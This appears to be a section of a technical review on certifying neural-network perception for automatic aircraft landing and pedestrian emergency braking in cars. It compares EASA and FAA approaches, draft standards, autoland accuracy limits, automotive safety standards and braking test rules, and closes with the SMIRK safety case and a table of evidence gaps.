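Certification of conventional airborne software starts by assigning a design assurance level based on how serious the consequences of an error could be: A for catastrophic consequences, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for none. DO-178C requires more evidence at the higher levels but sets no failure rate for software. Developers instead have to show that written requirements cover what the software does, that the code traces back to those requirements, and that tests have exercised the code.

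*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists the points where a neural network breaks this scheme. A reviewer cannot tell what a single weight is for, and so cannot trace it to a requirement. Code coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute, also stops being informative. If a conventional program contains the rule "below 15 m, raise the nose" and no test goes below 15 m, the coverage figure shows that some code never ran. In a network, every image exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test image can give 100% coverage even if no test included fog.

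A perception contract restores some traceability. An engineer can derive the permitted error from the approach corridor, and a reviewer can follow that derivation down to the network's output, but nobody can continue it from the output to the weights. Valentin and colleagues used dictionary learning to look further inside a network, but they sorted its internal features into two broad groups and did not link any of them to a requirement.

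Engineers train networks on powerful computers, using software that may be unsuitable for an aircraft, and then convert them to run on a small onboard processor. The converted network can give slightly different estimates, so an error bound measured before the conversion needs to be checked again afterwards.

### EASA: evidence about data and training

EASA's response is *learning assurance*, which moves much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training process. The agency and Daedalean worked out an early version in 2020, with a camera landing system as their example. EASA's concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024, turns the idea into numbered objectives. As Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, an applicant has to:

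- define the operating conditions and show that the training and test data cover them and carry correct labels;
- choose performance measures and meet them on independent data;
- give a numerical bound on how well the network generalises to new data;
- show that small disturbances and adverse conditions do not upset it;
- show that conversion to the onboard computer does not degrade it;
- make its outputs understandable to developers and crew, and record data for monitoring and accident investigation.

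The generalisation bound is probably the hardest of these to supply. In classical learning theory, the bound depends on the complexity of the network and the number of training images. For a network with millions of weights, this limit on the error rate is often above 100%, and therefore uninformative. A bound calculated from held-out images is far tighter, but for landing, the sample size has to be the number of airports rather than the number of images. EASA has funded research on the problem in a project called MLEAP, which also studied robustness and whether a dataset is complete and representative.

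How much an applicant must show also depends on the pilot's role. EASA divides applications into three levels. At level 1, the system helps a person who decides and acts. At level 2, it can act by itself while the person keeps full oversight and can override it. At level 3, it has full authority, with remote monitoring or none. A camera system that displays the runway's position would be level 1. It would be level 2 if it landed the aircraft while the pilot watched, and level 3 if it had to land the aircraft because the pilot had collapsed.

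The criticality limit is a bigger obstacle. EASA will initially accept supervised networks only if no item in the learned part has assurance level A or B, and it permits no reduction in level for items within that part. In fog, an undetected position error just above the runway can destroy the aircraft, which points to level A. The learned part could stay at level C only if a conventional system outside it, developed to the higher level, reliably caught its errors. The runway-corner test cannot do this alone, because it misses errors that are consistent across all the corners and relies on the network's own standard deviations. An independent sensor could catch more errors, but the aircraft might not need the camera if that sensor were accurate enough to catch every dangerous one.

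Some projects are going ahead under these limits. EASA is already applying its first two concept papers to them through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project where the general rules do not fit.

EASA's general rules for AI in aviation are not yet final. In November 2025 it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. EASA presents it as the aviation counterpart of the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not level 3. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and add the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that, in September 2026, EASA had yet to respond to comments on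 the first proposal or publish the second. EASA (2026) has also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds level 3 and reinforcement learning.

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific authorities in September, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask an applicant early on. They include what the system should not be used for, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge cases, and how the operator will notice that performance is getting worse. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, as the BlueCruise crashes illustrate.

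### The FAA: one project at a time

The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that the safety of machine-learning systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". But the agency has chosen to learn from individual applications before writing general rules. Each applicant proposes how to show compliance, and the applicant and the FAA record their agreement in an issue paper.

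Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the first notable case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The network is at level D because the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins had to document the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA accepted this as a means of compliance.

This precedent is useful for procedure but weak for landing. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs too much computing power, so engineers can presumably run the original on any input and compare the answers. They can't check a network that processes runway images this way, because there is no original algorithm to compare it with.

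The FAA has told industry that it expects applicants to specify and demonstrate a trained network's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its operating conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. These properties match the methods in the research literature fairly closely. Testing on held-out images gives an expected error, Hoeffding's inequality or conformal prediction gives a confidence, and a robustness proof bounds the sensitivity. Data completeness is harder to demonstrate because engineers can check coverage only of conditions that somebody has listed.

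The US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no drafts on 28 September 2026, so general FAA rules for learned systems do not appear imminent.

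### A joint standard, still in draft

Aircraft makers want one process that both authorities accept, as they have with DO-178C. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one. The draft, ARP6983/ED-324, treats each network, together with the processing before and after it, as a "machine learning constituent" with its own requirements, data, training and verification. Existing standards still apply to the software and hardware that run it.

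The first issue of the ARP6983 / ED-324 standard will cover only networks that learn by supervised training and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use the standard if the safety analysis calls for an assurance level above C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The standard also excludes cybersecurity and human factors.

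The standard has been delayed. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting documents, including worked examples, are due in June 2027.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more basic objection from the FAA, that the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. A team can curate its data carefully, document every training run and still produce a perception network that fails in glare. Testing the finished network is more likely to reveal the fault, but a test set assembled without a disciplined process may not contain glare. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the two authorities agreed in June 2026 to harmonise their approval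 of new technologies, but that agreement does not settle this difference.

| Document | What it covers | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Guidance for levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024 |
| EASA concept paper, proposed third issue | Adds level 3 and more kinds of AI | Comments closed 12 August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed March 2026, responses pending in September |
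| Second EASA proposal | Rules for each area of aviation | Still to come in September 2026 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Joint standard, up to level C | Draft, target 31 December 2026 |
| FAA issue papers | Agreed evidence for one project at a time | In use |

### How accurately an automatic landing must touch down

Rules for automatic landing itself are much older and include numerical limits. An earlier edition of EASA's European specification states the principle that automatic landing may not be less safe than manual landing. In the United States, the FAA's *AC 20-191* covers low-visibility landing and takes its criteria from older circulars. One of these, AC 120-28D, set the following limits for a system working normally, averaged over the expected range of wind and other conditions.

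| Event | Highest permitted probability per landing |
|---|---|
| Touching down less than 60 m past the runway threshold | 1 in a million |
| Touching down more than 823 m past the threshold | 1 in a million |
| Outer wheels more than 21 m from the centre line | 1 in a million |
| Load above the structural limit | 1 in a million |
| Dangerous bank angle | 1 in 10 million |

The European rules have a similar structure. EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* separately treats the case where the wind stays at its most adverse value. It also offers a simple check on vertical load: the aircraft must not descend faster at touchdown than 10 feet (3 m) per second or the rate used to certify its structure, whichever is greater.

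The sideways limit allows an Airbus A320 to land almost 17 m off centre, since its outer wheels are about 4.5 m from its centre line. The required probability is harder to demonstrate. Showing one in a million directly would take about three million landings without a failure, so manufacturers simulate the landings and check the simulator against far fewer real flights.

Simulation works for a radio landing system because engineers have well-established models of the beam's errors. The FAA's approach and landing criteria are tailored to radio beams and ground-corrected satellite signals, so an applicant with a camera would first have to agree with the authority on a model of the network's errors. A measured perception contract could be a starting point, but it is not enough. In the landing study by Li and colleagues, 1.4% of estimates fell outside the contract even in successful landings.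 A simulation meant to find one bad landing in a million has to model the size and duration of these stray estimates.

It is also unclear which limit applies to a network's mistakes. The limits in the table are for a working system, while failures have much stricter limits, down to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic ones. A broken radio receiver is a failure, but when a network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, the software has run exactly as built. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds, which suggests treating the mistake as ordinary inaccuracy. An authority that treated the mistake as a catastrophic failure would require a rate roughly a thousand times lower. Applicants need to settle this early, because the answer determines how much evidence they have to collect.

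### The autoland systems already in service

Two more small aircraft, both single-engine turboprops, gained approval to land themselves in autumn 2026. The FAA and EASA certified Safety Autoland on the Pilatus PC-12 PRO in September (Ryan, 2026, *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*). Epic Aircraft announced FAA certification for its E1000 AX at the end of that month (Ryan, 2026, *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification*). Both aircraft use Garmin's system, which takes over if the pilot is incapacitated. It chooses an airport by runway length, weather, terrain and remaining fuel, radios air traffic control, lands, stops and shuts down the engine.

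Garmin's system follows a satellite-guided approach using stored airport data, and a radio altimeter measures its height near the ground. It does not use a camera to find the runway, so although these approvals show that regulators will accept a landing without a pilot, they are no precedent for learned vision.

Emergency use also makes the safety case easier. If a pilot collapses once in a million flight hours and the system then fails once in a thousand attempts, the combination causes one crash in a billion flight hours. An airliner that used the same system for every landing would crash once in a thousand landings. The emergency system still must not switch on by mistake, since that would expose a healthy crew to the same risk.

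No comparable approval exists for landing an airliner by neural-network vision. Airbus's programme is still in research. Airbus describes the system as an additional source of position, which fits the current limits better than sole guidance would. If the aircraft can reject the camera's position when other navigation sources contradict it, the camera's errors are less serious and the vision system is more likely to stay at level C.

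### Three standards for one missed pedestrian

Three international standards for cars each cover different possible causes of an accident. Suppose a car fails to brake for a person in a dark coat.

ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software, such as a faulty memory chip that corrupts one of the network's weights. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how well the driver can control it, which gives an integrity level from A to D. Level D allows random hardware faults to violate the safety goal less than once in 100 million hours, but this limit does not cover the network's own perception errors.

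ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any fault, from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse. For example, every component may work, but the camera cannot make out a dark coat at night. Most of the perception errors in the research literature fall into this category. Engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to make the known hazards safe and find the unknown ones. Falsification is suited to finding unknown hazards, and the Markov models of pedestrian braking can estimate how often a known hazard leads to a collision.

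ISO/PAS 8800 also applies if the cause was training data with hardly anyone in dark clothing. This specification, published in December 2024, is specific to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the learned component, choosing and checking data, testing, monitoring in use, and an argument that ties the evidence together.

All three can apply to the same car, and none is law in itself. None sets a limit on the share of pedestrians a network may miss, which leaves that decision to the manufacturer.

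### What the braking rules test

The US rule on automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, sets pass/fail tests. In the pedestrian tests, a car approaches a mannequin and must not touch it. The rule applies to cars and light trucks, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles against it. The text issued in 2024 set a compliance deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. The industry's main US association challenged the rule in court in January 2025.

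| Pedestrian test | Light | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Adult crossing from the right | Day and night | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Adult running from the left | Day | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | Day | 10 to 50 km/h |
| Adult standing in the car's path | Day and night | 10 to 55 km/h |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction | Day and night | 10 to 65 km/h |

Two further tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, and must not brake sharply in either.

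These tests are demanding, especially the night tests, which address a known weakness of cameras. But a mannequin looks much the same in every run, so the tests cannot show which real people the network persistently misses. A modest number of runs also cannot establish that the failure rate is low.

The car must avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) by itself, and at up to 100 km/h (62 mph) if the driver also brakes. These tests take place in daylight. Both BlueCruise crashes happened in the dark at over 72 mph. At that speed the rule still requires the car to brake for a vehicle ahead, but not to avoid hitting it. The US has no corresponding standard for the following distance that adaptive cruise control keeps.

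Elsewhere, many countries apply UN regulations, under which an authority approves a vehicle type before it goes on sale. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans. In its daylight pedestrian test, a car must avoid the mannequin at speeds up to about 40 km/h, but a car travelling at 60 km/h may hit it at up to 35 km/h. The regulation allows up to 10% of the pedestrian test runs to fail. This is sensible for outdoor tests, where wind and timing vary, but it is a much looser standard than the failure probabilities used in aviation.

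Two other UN regulations require more than track tests. No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, and No. 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. Under both, the manufacturer has to explain its safety concept to an authority, which audits it. The manufacturer could include a perception contract or a reachability proof in this explanation, but neither regulation requires a proof about the network.

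An advantage of this approach is that the same test applies to radar, lidar, a conventional program or a network, and it measures the outcome for the pedestrian. A rule that required proofs about a network could become obsolete with the next design. However, the authority learns little about situations outside the test scenarios unless it also examines the manufacturer's own evidence.

### SMIRK: a complete argument for one brake

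An authority that examines such evidence needs an argument connecting it to safety. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) gives a full example of such an argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Its radar tracks objects ahead, and if a collision is less than four seconds away, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network rejects inputs unlike the training data. The car brakes only if the first network detects a pedestrian and the second accepts the input.

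The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about machine learning. Each step has to justify the next:

1. *System requirement.* The car must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian.
2. *Network requirements.* The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m. In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss any pedestrian in more than one image. Further requirements limit false detections and position errors.
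3. *Data.* The simulated images have to cover the permitted conditions, which are a straight country road in clear daylight. Some show cones, cylinders and other shapes in place of a person, to test for false braking.
4. *Tests.* The researchers test the network on separate images, including subsets such as distant or running pedestrians, and then test the whole car in simulation.
5. *Monitor.* The second network guards against inputs that the data did not cover.

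The link between the first two steps is the weakest. The researchers adapted the figures for the network from an earlier study rather than calculating them from the car's braking. Their requirement on sequences is sensible, but it still allows one sequence in a hundred to be arbitrarily bad. If the bad sequences all show the same people, the network could miss one pedestrian in a hundred from first sight to impact and still meet the requirement. A limit on the share of pedestrians missed for too long for the car to stop would close this gap. Engineers could derive that limit from the stopping distance, but testing it would take many more separate encounters.

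The other main weakness is that the training images, the test images and the trial drives all come from the same simulator. In an earlier study, *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2021), Borg and others tested a pedestrian detection system in two commercial simulators and got considerably different results. SMIRK's argument is therefore convincing only for its simulated road, which is all the researchers claim.

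Its structure has held up better than its numbers. ISO/PAS 8800 now calls for a similar assurance argument, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee behind ARP6983/ED-324 drew on AMLAS. Neither document supplies the missing derivation of a permitted miss rate from the requirement that the vehicle be safe. Perception contracts, weakest assumptions and Markov models can provide it, so this is where the research methods can contribute most to a safety case.

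### Each demand and the evidence for it

| Demand | Evidence available | Gap left |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements traceable to the implementation (DO-178C) | Perception contracts and weakest assumptions trace safety down to the network's output | No trace from the output to the weights |
| Data that cover the operating conditions (EASA, ISO/PAS 8800) | Datasets sampled from a stated domain, such as LARD 2.0 | Real images in bad weather, and conditions nobody listed |
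| A bound on error with new data (EASA, FAA) | Statistical bounds from held-out images | Few independent airports or encounters |
| Limited sensitivity to input changes (EASA, FAA) | Robustness proofs, including joint limits on keypoints | Small images and slight changes only |
| Touchdown outside the limits at most once in a million landings (FAA) | Simulated landings and reachability proofs | No agreed model of a network's errors |
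| Assurance level A or B for critical functions | Conventional monitors and independent sensors around the network | No accepted route for the network itself |
| Monitoring in operation (EASA, ISO/PAS 8800) | Corner tests, domain monitors and sensor comparison | Errors consistent with every available check |
| No contact in set pedestrian tests (FMVSS 127) | Track tests of the whole car | People and scenes unlike the tests |
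| Acceptably low risk from unknown scenarios (ISO 21448) | Falsification and Markov models | How often undiscovered scenarios occur |
| One argument that joins the evidence (ISO/PAS 8800) | The SMIRK safety case | Miss rates not derived from braking, and simulated data only |
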